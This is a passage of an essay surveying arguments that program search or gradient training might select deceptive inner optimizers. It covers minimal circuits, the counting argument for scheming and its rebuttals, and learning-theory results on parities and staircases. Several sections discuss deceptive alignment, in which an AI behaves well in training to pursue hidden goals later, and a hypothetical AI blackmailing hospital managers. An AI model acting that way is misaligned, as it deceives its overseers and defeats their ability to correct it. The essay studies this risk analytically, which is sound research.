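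David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously for a reason specific to Solomonoff induction, which gives no special weight to the hypothesis that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. He still has many reservations. A commenter objected that any real robot would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply. This objection doesn't apply to the more general version, but that is a different argument, about what a very capable AI might come to believe, and it has little to do with which network gradient descent selects.

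Another argument about short programs involves no other universes. Evan Hubinger (2019) begins *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* with the claim that the simplest program for a sufficiently complex task is probably a powerful search procedure combined with a simple goal. Most simple goals are not what the designers want, but deceptive alignment would let a system with almost any of them do well in training. The simplest program is therefore unlikely to be aligned. Hubinger adds in a footnote that this example does not straightforwardly generalise to actual machine learning systems. Like Xu's argument, Hubinger's requires a search that prefers short programs and doesn't limit their running time, because a short search procedure stores little knowledge and must run longer to compensate.

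### The smallest circuit

Because each step of a computation adds to the size of a circuit, Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimizer. He suspected it can't.

Suppose a circuit of 1,000 gates predicts the weather because it has some other goal and has worked out that good predictors survive. It uses 100 gates to consider whether to predict well and 900 to make the prediction. The first part outputs "yes" on every input that matters. In Christiano's words, "we could just skip straight to the answer" by replacing those 100 gates with a fixed "yes". The resulting circuit of about 900 gates would predict equally well and could never decide to stop, so the original was not the smallest circuit.

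This is an intuition, not a proof. Christiano found it hard to say exactly what counts as an inner optimizer, and he expected better definitions to emerge only while solving the problem. He also noted that the example assumes the engineer can tell which 100 gates do the scheming, when those gates could be tangled up with the rest of the circuit in an extremely complex way. In the worst case the circuit is cryptographically obfuscated, or scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure can take it apart. No efficient method could then turn every deceptive circuit into a smaller honest one, which rules out most of the obvious ways to prove the conjecture.

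The conjecture may still be true, because a smaller circuit can exist even if nobody has an efficient way to find it. Obfuscation also usually makes a circuit much larger, so an obfuscated circuit is unlikely to be the smallest one.

Even a proof of the conjecture would have little direct bearing on neural networks. The conjecture requires a search that finds the smallest circuit, whereas engineers fix the size of a network before they train it. A network that wastes a tenth of its operations takes as much computation to run as one of the same size that wastes none. Training puts some pressure against waste, because the network could use those operations to reduce its loss, but this is much weaker than a guarantee that no waste remains. Christiano thought the question had little importance of its own, because almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity. He gave the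 example of weight sharing, where a network uses the same weights in many places. An image network may apply one small edge detector at a million positions. A circuit needs a million copies of the detector, but a description of the network has to include it only once.

### Fast learners and slow policies

In answer to Christiano's question, Hubinger argued that even the smallest circuit can be deceptive, because the fastest way to solve a varied collection of tasks may be to learn. Suppose each task is a puzzle that supplies some labelled pictures and asks for the label of a new one. The smallest circuit that solves all the puzzles might contain a training routine that searches for a good policy for the current puzzle and then runs that policy. Hubinger shows that if this routine finds a deceptive policy on one puzzle, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

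To construct this task, he describes each puzzle as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for what happens next, a reward for each step, and a probability for each starting state. He then combines the states of all the puzzles into one large process. Every state keeps its original actions and rewards, and no action leads from one puzzle to another. The process starts by randomly selecting a puzzle and then one of that puzzle's starting states.

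A circuit's expected reward in the big process equals its average reward over the original puzzles. The two problems therefore have the same smallest circuit, the one with the training routine. When the randomly chosen puzzle is the bad one, this circuit finds the deceptive policy and runs it. By Hubinger's definition, a circuit is deceptive if it behaves deceptively on at least one input, so the smallest circuit for the big process is deceptive.

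A search for small circuits can end up running a policy that wastes gates on deception, because the smallest search procedure doesn't find the smallest policy. Suppose that finding some policy that works takes 1,000 gates and running it takes 50, while finding the smallest policy takes 5,000 gates and running it takes 20. The smallest circuit overall uses the first method, for a total of 1,050 gates instead of 5,020, even though its policy uses more gates. Selecting for a small circuit overall therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy it finds is small. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", and thinks an objective that solved it might defeat his counterexample.

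Rohin Shah was not convinced that the smallest circuit would learn. People use machine learning for tasks like recognising images because they can't write the program directly. But the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anyone could write, so it could contain a good policy for every puzzle and a set of "if" statements that choose among them. Shah pointed out that, by Christiano's intuition, if we can skip the scheming and keep its answer, we can also skip the learning and keep the policy it would have found.

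Hubinger replied that a lookup table grows with the number of puzzles while a learning routine does not. If each table entry takes 100 gates and the routine takes 1,050 in all, the table is smaller for ten puzzles and larger for eleven. He also said he would be surprised if a table could beat something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, because there are so many such functions. Shah agreed that a table won't work for an unlimited set of inputs, but he still expected the best circuit to consist of very good shortcuts that solve the problems directly. He thought one learns when one doesn't know enough to write down the shortcuts. Neither could prove his case, because nobody knows what the smallest circuits for such collections of problems look like.

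The proof leaves this question open. A commenter noticed that it never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works equally well for any other property. For example, if the smallest circuit for a collection of puzzles prints the number 7 on one of them, the smallest circuit for the combined task also prints 7 on some input. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches or learns. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a collection of one. The commenter concluded that the two problems are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and said he had included the story about learning to make its assumptions plausible. The combined-task construction is therefore valid, but the case for deception depends on whether the smallest solution really learns and whether that learning really leads to deception.

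For gradient training, the result matters mainly as a warning. Some people had hoped to prevent deception by penalising slow computation, since a deceptive system has to spend time checking whether it is still in training. Hubinger's argument suggests that such a penalty wouldn't be enough for a system that learns new policies while it runs, though he left open whether it could be part of a solution. The result does not predict that a typical network will be deceptive, and gradient descent does not search for minimal circuits.

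### A fixed budget of computation

On AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety, Hubinger gave two reasons to expect trained networks to search internally: search works well in new situations, and it is a relatively simple procedure. He gives simplicity so much weight because, when a network that searches and one that relies on rules of thumb do equally well in training, only the inductive bias determines which one training produces.

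An objection from 2022 concerns what "simple" means here. The shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it until it happens to be in order. This takes a line or two of code, but ten items need about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A fixed sequence of 29 comparisons also sorts any ten items and finishes almost immediately, but its description is longer because it has to list which positions to compare. Human programmers often prefer short code because their own time is scarcer than the computer's. A neural network is in the opposite position, because each pass from input to output allows a fixed number of operations, while a network with a billion weights still has a billion weights after training, however simple or complicated its behaviour.

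Any capacity a network uses to generate and compare options is unavailable for computing a better direct answer. According to the objection, gradient descent will therefore tend to find large collections of rules of thumb instead of explicit searches. This undermines the inference, in the usual argument for inner optimizers, that a program will be selected because it is short. It also challenges the premise of Hubinger's reduction that learning or searching is the most efficient way to do the job, though Hubinger was asking whether deception is ever possible and the objection is about what usually happens.

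One reply is that search can work without trying thousands of options. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and using analogies, and they may examine only a few complete solutions. A network could likewise combine learned rules of thumb with a small amount of search, which would need far less computation than brute force. The objection is strong against brute-force search but weaker against this kind of general problem-solving, which is what makes inner optimizers worrying. Some trained networks seem to carry out a few steps of optimization within a single pass.

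Another reply is that a search over weights may favour simple functions even though every network has the same number of weights. If more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, a search that starts from random weights is more likely to end at the simple one. Researchers have measured such a bias in small networks. But a function that many settings produce need not be the output of a short program that runs for a long time, so the bias does not necessarily favour programs that perform search.

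Current language models have also loosened the limit on computation. A model produces text one token at a time, rereading what it has written before each new token, so a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes. The model can write down several plans, compare them and choose one, which is search in the narrowest sense. At least some of this planning is in text that people can read. The objection that a fixed computation budget rules out extended planning is therefore much weaker for the system as a whole than for a single pass. The written search doesn't show that the model has a goal of its own, because it may serve whatever goal is in the user's request.

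### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting deception makes no claim about the length of programs. It starts from the number of goals that are compatible with good behaviour in training. Joe Carlsmith set it out in his report *Scheming AIs*, where a "schemer" is roughly a deceptively aligned system that seeks power. The argument goes as follows:

1. A system that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
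2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get a high reward, because behaving well in training helps it to pursue that goal later.
3. There are therefore more schemers with a high reward than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to select a schemer.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network that has learned a real pattern must give specific answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training data can answer them in any way. There are therefore more networks that memorise, so by the counting argument we should expect gradient descent to select one.

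They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training data contained 992 problems. The number of ways to fill in the remaining answers is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008, which has about 430 million digits. One of these picked at random would give the right answer to only about one new problem in 20,000. But networks trained on such problems do learn to add numbers they have not seen.

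Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, deliberately trained networks that did well on the training data but badly on everything else. Gradient descent on the ordinary objective passed close to many of these bad networks but ended at a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data. Its result is clearly not a random draw from all the functions that fit the training data.

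Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. Similarly, we can't say how likely a random AI is to be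 a schemer until we know how training selects it.

Defenders of the argument responded that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. A commenter on Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) noted that the people best known for counting arguments, such as Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions and would rather count programs or settings of a network's weights. This can reverse the result. For example, if all programs are 20 bits long and one that has learned the real pattern needs only 5 bits, the other 15 make no difference, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs compute this one function. If a memoriser needs 12 bits to store the training data and its last 8 bits determine what it does with new questions, there are 256 different memorisers. Memorisers then outnumber the real pattern by 256 to 1 if we count functions, but programs that have learned the real pattern outnumber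 memorisers by 128 to 1 if we count programs. Counting programs therefore does not predict that networks should memorise, so the parody does not refute this version of the argument.

Steven Byrnes explained in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay how this kind of counting might still favour schemers. The phrase "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". Similarly, a program that leaves its goal unspecified and uses whatever random bits come next has more free bits than one with a particular goal. If specifying the right goal takes 10 bits, programs with an arbitrary goal outnumber those with the right one by about 1,000 to 1. But an arbitrary goal leads to good behaviour in training only if the program can also work out that good behaviour serves its goal. If this extra reasoning takes 15 bits, programs with the right goal outnumber the schemers by 32 to 1.

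The result therefore depends on how much the extra reasoning adds to the program. Byrnes argued that it adds little, because a powerful AI will already be able to plan and deceive. He granted that deception also takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that this counts against schemers if computation is scarce. Both points seem reasonable. They also suggest that the argument is much weaker for a system that can't yet plan far ahead. Byrnes said as much about a small game-playing agent, but was unsure about current language models.

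Belrose and Pope also object that real networks probably don't have a separate slot for a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it generates enough plans, it might fail by telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. It would not scheme by blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the second program learned from ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. The example shows that an explicit objective inside a system need not become the goal of the whole system, but it is less informative about an AI that understands its own situation and can predict what blackmail would achieve.

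They also claim that the known inductive bias of networks counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it is no longer under test. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That seems too confident, because the failure of an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, and they spend only a few lines of their essay on inductive bias.

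Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he prefers a looser version of the argument. He thinks there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so without some reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. They reply that the same could once have been said about memorising. But that worry was not obviously foolish before anyone had seen large networks generalise. We have since learned that gradient descent favours some kind of function. If it favours simple ones, we don't yet know whether a schemer with a simple goal is among them.

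A reviewer of their essay pointed to a case in which the preference helped. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned none of them. However, the agent was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment does not test the second premise of the counting argument.

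The dispute was still going on in 2026. In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a critic argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any set of possible goals, unless someone builds a lot of specific information into the way of choosing. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that of all the possible strands of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces friendly AI just as reliably. The author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how AI systems are actually trained.

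## Theorems on what program search and gradient training can find

Learning theorists have proved many theorems about the searches themselves, and these are stronger evidence than counting arguments. The theorems treat separately how many examples a search needs, how much computation it takes, and whether it is certain to return the best candidate. Program search needs few examples and can guarantee the best candidate, but it takes far too long. Gradient training is fast but guarantees little, and the number of examples it needs depends heavily on what it has to learn.

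### How many examples are enough

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidates, at least one of which labels every example correctly, and returns any candidate that fits all *m* training examples. The risk is that it returns one that fits them by luck. Call a candidate bad if it gets more than a fraction *e* of new examples wrong. Such a candidate is right on one random example with a probability below 1 − *e*, so it is right on all *m* with a probability below (1 − *e*)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−*em*). There are no more than |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| exp(−*em*). This stays within an allowed failure rate *d* if

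*m* ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*.

For the 10²⁰ programs of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 10, ln |H| is 46.1. With an allowed error of 5 per cent and an allowed failure rate of 1 per cent, *m* is (46.1 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 1,000 examples. That is few for so large a set, but a computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 3,200 years to test them all. Each further symbol adds only 46 examples but multiplies the time by ten. Any of these programs fits into 67 bits, so Opt would need only the compute of 67 runs of U, each of which tests one program on the thousand examples.

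Singhal and colleagues prove a version of the bound for length-first enumeration, where the learner doesn't know in advance how long the right program is. In this version, the figure rises only to about 1,150.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the learner found its candidate, so the bound also covers gradient training whenever the trained network fits the data. The bound is much less useful for a large network. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, for which the formula gives 1.6 trillion examples. Networks with far more weights than training examples often do well on new data, and the bound can't explain why. In a 2017 experiment recounted in the essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on real labels, and it generalised well. They then trained the same network on random labels, and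 it fitted those almost perfectly too. The set of candidates was the same size both times, so its size can't be what made the network generalise.

In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), Abbe, Kamath and colleagues point out that most of the weight settings that fit a very large network to its training data would perform very badly on new data. Gradient training must therefore succeed because of an inductive bias toward the unusual settings that perform well. Opt has no such bias, so it would be a poor way to choose such a network's weights.

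### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to compute a gradient is to change each weight slightly, one at a time, and rerun the network to measure how the loss changes. A network with seven billion weights would need seven billion extra runs for a single training step.

Backpropagation, the standard method, computes the same list with about as much extra computation as two more runs. Suppose a network has two weights in a row and computes *h* = *w*₁*x* and then *y* = *w*₂*h*. Let *x* = 2, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 5, so that *h* = 6 and *y* = 30, and suppose the loss rises by one unit for each unit of *y*. The program works backwards from the loss. The loss rises by 6 per unit of *w*₂, because *w*₂ multiplies *h*, and by 5 per unit of *h*. Multiplying the 5 by *x* gives 10, the rate for *w*₁. If there were a thousand weights before *h*, they could all reuse the 5, so the program would not have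 to trace the later part of the network again for each one. Each multiplication in the forward run leads to at most two in the backward run, one for the weight and one for the value it multiplied. Computing the gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three forward runs, however many weights there are.

This allows a comparison of the compute that training and Opt require. The arithmetic below assumes that the backward run takes twice as much compute as the forward run, that training goes through the data once, and that updating the weights takes negligible compute. U scores a network by running it on the whole dataset, and Opt chooses all 7 billion weights at 16 bits each.

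| Method | Forward evaluations of the dataset | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of gradient training | 3 | Local improvement from small steps |
| A single gradient, found by changing one weight at a time | 7 × 10⁹ | The same |
| Opt | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | The best setting of the weights |
| Brute force | A number with 34 billion digits | The best setting of the weights |

Opt looks impossibly fast next to brute force, but it uses about 37 billion times as much compute as one pass of training, and several hundred million times as much as a hundred passes. Opt is magical because of the guarantee it gives for that much compute.

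Nobody with access to Opt would use it this way. Opt needs one run of U for each bit of the program, so a million-bit program would take a million runs, though each might take far less compute than running a large network. Its user therefore has a reason to look for short programs even if U doesn't favor them. An engineer using gradients has no such reason, because the number of runs needed for a gradient doesn't rise with the number of weights, although each run of a larger network does take more compute.

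### Why nobody can promise the best network

There is strong evidence that no efficient version of gradient descent, however clever, can guarantee finding the best weights for a network of fixed size. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest that minimising the training error of a network with just two hidden units (units between the input and the output) is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even if another network of the same shape produced the labels, so that a perfect setting of the weights exists. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best weights in every case. Opt does find them, because scoring a proposed setting takes only a single run over the data.

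Minimal circuits are no easier to find. Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020) show in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* that it is NP-hard even to determine the size of the smallest circuit that fits a given list of labelled inputs. They prove the same for the smallest circuit that computes a complete function with several output bits. The question was still open for complete functions with one output bit when they wrote. They also show that anyone with a method for determining the minimum size could use it to construct the circuit itself, much as a series of yes/no answers is enough to build Opt.

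NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and the data engineers care about may be much easier. Ilango and colleagues explain that learning circuits from random examples corresponds to an average-case version of the problem. Nobody knows whether an efficient method for the average case would also give one for the worst case. An engineer can also avoid the difficulty by training a network much larger than the task requires. The theorem about two hidden units doesn't rule out that some larger network is easy to find.

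Cryptography closes off that escape for some tasks. A *pseudorandom function* turns an input and a secret key into an output that nobody without the key can efficiently tell from a coin toss. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the output is a single bit. There are 2¹²⁸ candidate functions, so by the sample bound about 1,900 examples are enough to pick out a good one. Opt could find a key that fits them with the compute of 128 runs. But a practical learner that predicted new outputs with 95 per cent accuracy would be a way of telling them from coin tosses, which is exactly what the definition excludes. It makes no difference how large the learner's network is, as long as its size stays polynomial, or whether the learner uses gradients at all. (When Singhal and colleagues tried a task built from a cryptographic hash function, every method they tested stayed close to chance.)

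The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but nearly all of modern cryptography would fail without them. If they do, there are short programs that the data determine almost completely but that no feasible search will find. An argument about the highest-scoring program can then be sound for Opt but irrelevant to training. The hidden trigger made of two prime factors, from Christiano's exchange with Ofer, is a similar case.

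### Parities, where near misses earn nothing

Pseudorandom functions are hard for every efficient method to learn. *Parities* are more informative about gradient training because a different method learns them easily. A parity is defined by a hidden set of positions in a string of *n* bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. Suppose *n* = 3 and the labelled examples are 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 001 → 1. The third example shows that the last bit counts. The second then shows that the middle bit doesn't, and the first shows that the first bit does. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination solves such equations in polynomial time.

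If the secret consists of 10 positions out of 100, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possibilities. Any wrong possibility mislabels half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong ones that remain, and 51 examples leave only the right one with a probability of 99 per cent. A search that relies on gradual improvement does much worse, because a guess that includes nine of the ten positions agrees with the labels exactly half the time, the same as a guess that includes none.

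Michael Kearns's *statistical query* model makes this precise. A learner in this model never sees individual examples. It can ask only for averages over the data, such as how often the label is 1 when the third bit is 1, and each answer has a small error. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states that about *k* log *n* examples contain enough information to learn a parity of *k* bits out of *n*, but a learner restricted to averages needs on the order of *nᵏ* queries. Gaussian elimination also fails if a few labels are wrong. Most theorists believe that the number of steps any method needs then grows roughly as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*, and several cryptographic schemes depend on this being true.

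A gradient is an average over examples, so the limit seems to apply to gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that it does when each step uses a large number of examples and the updates contain a little noise. In their general theorem, the accuracy after training is at most

1/2 + (*J*/σ) × (1/*m* + *C*)^(1/4).

Here σ is the size of the noise and *m* is the number of examples in each gradient. *C* is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. *J* measures how far the gradients would push the network in total if the labels were random. For parities of *k* bits, *C* is one divided by the number of possible secrets, which is tiny unless *k* is small. If *m* is also large, the accuracy can't rise much above one half. For a secret that may contain any number of the *n* positions,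 a sharper version covers up to 2^(*n*/10) steps, provided *n* is large enough. When *n* is 500, that is about 10¹⁵ steps.

The theorem holds for any network of polynomial size and any starting weights. The required noise can be exponentially small, and Gaussian elimination would still work with the same amount of noise in the labels. Gradient descent fails because the average gradients for different secrets are so similar that even this little noise hides the difference.

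Gradient training can, however, learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen network designs on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, in batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. The error typically stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell abruptly.

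The paper gives good reasons to doubt that training succeeds by random search, although it looks that way. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any other particular try, but none of a million repeated runs finished anywhere near that early. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and very little on which examples were drawn. The paper's explanation is that the average gradient has slightly larger entries for the secret bits from the beginning, and training amplifies this difference step by step, long before it affects the error.

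This shows that gradient training can find a sparse rule even though nothing in the network favours sparse rules, but not that training is a good way to find parities. For 4 bits out of 30, a program that tried every 4-bit subset would need at most 27,405 tests, most of which would end after a couple of examples. Training time also grew faster in the larger experiments than the pattern from the small ones would suggest.

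In 2025, Singhal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed by a version of gradient descent that changes one weight at a time and records each example's contribution in *b* bits. To get the error below a quarter reliably on every possible secret, this method needs a number of fresh examples at least proportional to √*N* / 2ᵇ, where *N* is the number of possible secrets. For a secret of 10 bits out of 100, and leaving out the unknown constant, that is about 16,000 examples if *b* is 8 and about 64 if *b* is 16. The sample bound for program search at the same error is about 130, so the theorem doesn't show that this kind of training needs more examples than program search when *b* is 16. It also doesn't cover ordinary training, which changes all the weights at once.

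### Learning in steps

Most things worth learning are less perverse than a parity, because part of the answer is worth something by itself. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how much partial answers help. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that a parity is simply the product of the secret bits, and compare two targets:

*z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄ and *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄.

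The second is a staircase. A network can learn that *z*₁ matters because the first term, *z*₁, predicts part of the target by itself. Once the network has learned *z*₁, the term *z*₁*z*₂ gives a clear signal about *z*₂, and so on for the later terms. For the single product, the network has to find all four bits at once from a weak signal. With *n* input bits, an untrained network's gradient has a correlation of roughly *n*^(−3/2) with each of the right bits, which is 0.001 for *n* = 100.

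The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. In *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ + *z*₂*z*₃*z*₄*z*₅*z*₆*z*₇, the terms add one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary network, trained on a fresh example at each step, needs about *n*^(*L*−1) steps for a target with leap *L*, or about *n* steps if *L* is 1. With 100 input bits, that would be about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

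The staircase is the harder target for program search. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four bits out of 100, and each choice gives one product but 24 staircases, because the order of the bits matters in a staircase. A program that tried every candidate would therefore have up to 24 times as much work with the staircase, which also takes longer to write down. Yet gradient training learns the staircase in a ten-thousandth of the steps it needs for the product, which a simplicity bias measured in description length would not predict.

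The leap also predicts the order in which a network learns. In one experiment with 100 input bits, the target was the sum of *z*₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the terms in that order, and its error fell in four drops separated by long plateaus. The plateaus were roughly as long as the leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5 would suggest.

The conjecture covers a wide range of networks, but the proof covers only two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, trained one layer after the other with some technical restrictions on the training steps. It establishes the step-by-step pattern only when the leaps get larger as training goes on. Abbe and colleagues also assume that the target depends on a small, fixed number of the inputs. They expect training to need fewer examples when it reuses the same ones many times, as it often does, but they leave this case to later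 work.

Skewed inputs can supply steps that the target lacks. Suppose that each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time and the target is again *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃*z*₄. The average label is then 0.125 when *z*₁ is +1 and −0.125 when it is −1, while an irrelevant bit makes no difference, so each secret bit can be detected separately. Barak and colleagues mention several theorems in which networks learn parities efficiently under such favourable assumptions. The hardness of parities therefore depends partly on perfectly uniform random inputs, which are rare outside theorems and cryptography.

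*Deep learning as program synthesis* treats the efficiency of gradient training as a mystery. Every known way of approximating Solomonoff induction takes exponential time, whereas gradient descent uses only local information yet finds good solutions. Staircases may be part of the explanation. If the patterns in language and images mostly build on simpler patterns that are useful on their own, a local search can learn them one after another. This is a guess about real-world data that the theorems don't establish. The leap gives a numerical measure of what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. A mechanism that improves performance only when ten separate parts are in place is slow for gradient training to find, even if it can be written as a short program. Nobody has proved whether an inner optimizer is such a mechanism or has a staircase leading up to it.

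Intermediate reasoning steps can also serve as a staircase. The parity of 10 bits out of 100 has leap 10 and by the formula needs about 10¹⁸ steps. If the target also includes the running products *z*₁*z*₂, *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃, and so on up to all ten, the first term adds two bits and each later one adds a single bit, so the leap falls to 2 and the formula gives about 100 steps. This applies the conjecture to a simple network that outputs a sum. A language model that writes out its reasoning is more complicated, but the mechanism ought to be similar when people train one on worked solutions. It depends on somebody supplying the right intermediate results. If the training rewards only the final answer, a solution that includes nine of the ten bits is right half the time, no more often than a guess, so the original difficulty returns.

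### Networks built to emulate other learners

The leap results assume that the network starts from random weights. Abbe and Sandon consider networks whose starting weights are chosen by hand. They prove that if some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then there is a network of polynomial size on which stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step, learns the same functions almost as accurately. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the class is the right one. Gaussian elimination learns parities of any size in polynomial time, so a network of this kind can learn them too.

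Abbe and Sandon get this result by building a computer out of the network. Some weights serve as memory, and groups of units serve as logic circuits that carry out the emulated algorithm. They design the network so that a gradient step writes the desired values into the memory and leaves the circuits unchanged. A correct prediction produces no gradient, so the network would record only the examples it got wrong, which are a biased sample of the data. To prevent this, they add random bits to the inputs. The construction tolerates a moderate amount of noise. A single network can also emulate a general procedure that learns whatever any algorithm could learn within a fixed polynomial limit on time and examples.

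Their theorem about parities does not rule this out, because it limits training only when each gradient averages over many examples. When each gradient uses a single example (*m* = 1), the theorem's bound on accuracy is too loose to exclude anything. A single example contains details that averaging obscures. Engineers use small batches mainly because they take less computation, but here the small batch also makes the method more powerful.

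Abbe, Kamath and colleagues showed a year later that numerical precision matters as well as batch size. Let *b* now stand for the number of examples in a batch and ρ for the rounding error in each gradient entry. If *b*ρ is below 1/8, gradient descent on a suitable network can emulate any learner that works from examples. If *b*ρ² is larger than a certain logarithmic term, gradient descent can do no more than a learner restricted to statistical queries. With batches of 1,000, 13 bits of precision are enough for emulation. With 8 bits, the proof of emulation covers batches of up to 31, and the limit to statistical queries applies only when *b* exceeds some multiple of 65,536. Nobody has settled what happens in between. The same pattern holds when gradients are computed over the whole dataset, so this form of training can also emulate any learner that works from examples if the gradients are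 precise enough.

The proof relies on recovering a single example from averages. In a batch of four, the fraction of examples with a given property must be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so a precise enough answer reveals the exact count. If two of the four examples begin with 1, for example, the learner takes a fresh batch and counts the examples that begin with 11. If there is exactly one, the averages of the remaining bits, taken over examples that begin with 11, give the rest of that example. If there are several, the learner adds another bit to the prefix and tries again.

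These results show that the statistical query lower bounds apply to training on small batches if the gradients are coarse enough for the size of the batch. With more precise gradients, the bounds hold only for particular kinds of network. A common shorthand omits this condition. Singhal and colleagues, for instance, describe small-batch training as approximately a statistical query method, to which the lower bounds transfer directly.

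Engineers normally start training from random weights, whereas the emulating networks in these proofs start with a working computer built in. The 2021 paper's version also needs an unusual response function for its units, made of five straight pieces. Its flat middle piece keeps rounding errors from gradually shifting the weights. The leap conjecture of Abbe and colleagues excludes such networks by assumption. They point out that requiring a random first layer would not be enough to exclude them, because a designer could put the computer in the later layers. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run an algorithm by training a network to emulate it instead of running it directly.

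For random starting weights, they conjecture that training will fail if the target has almost no correlation with the outputs of untrained networks, even without added noise and with one example per step. A symmetry argument already proves this for parities when training uses full gradients with noise. A network whose weights are all drawn independently from the same distribution treats every input position alike, so if it can't learn a typical secret, it can't learn any particular one of about the same size.

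The emulating network also matters to alignment researchers because the learning algorithm inside it determines what is learned from the examples, while gradient descent only stores that algorithm's working memory in the weights. The inductive bias is then that of the emulated algorithm, which could be a program search with a time limit. The network's designer built that algorithm in deliberately, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training from random weights would produce one. Large language models fall somewhere between the two cases when developers train them further on a new task. Their weights are no longer random, because earlier training has given them useful structure, but no one designed that structure to emulate a learning algorithm.

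## Experiments that sample or mutate network weights instead of following gradients

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues reasoned that most weight settings that fit the training data would do badly on new data, so gradient training must have a useful bias of its own. Researchers can check this without gradients by drawing all of a network's weights at random many times and keeping the networks that fit the training data. Only the architecture and the distribution of the random weights can then favour one fitting network over another. If these networks compute much the same functions as trained ones, an idealised model that ignores the path of training leaves out less than it might seem to.

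### What random weights compute

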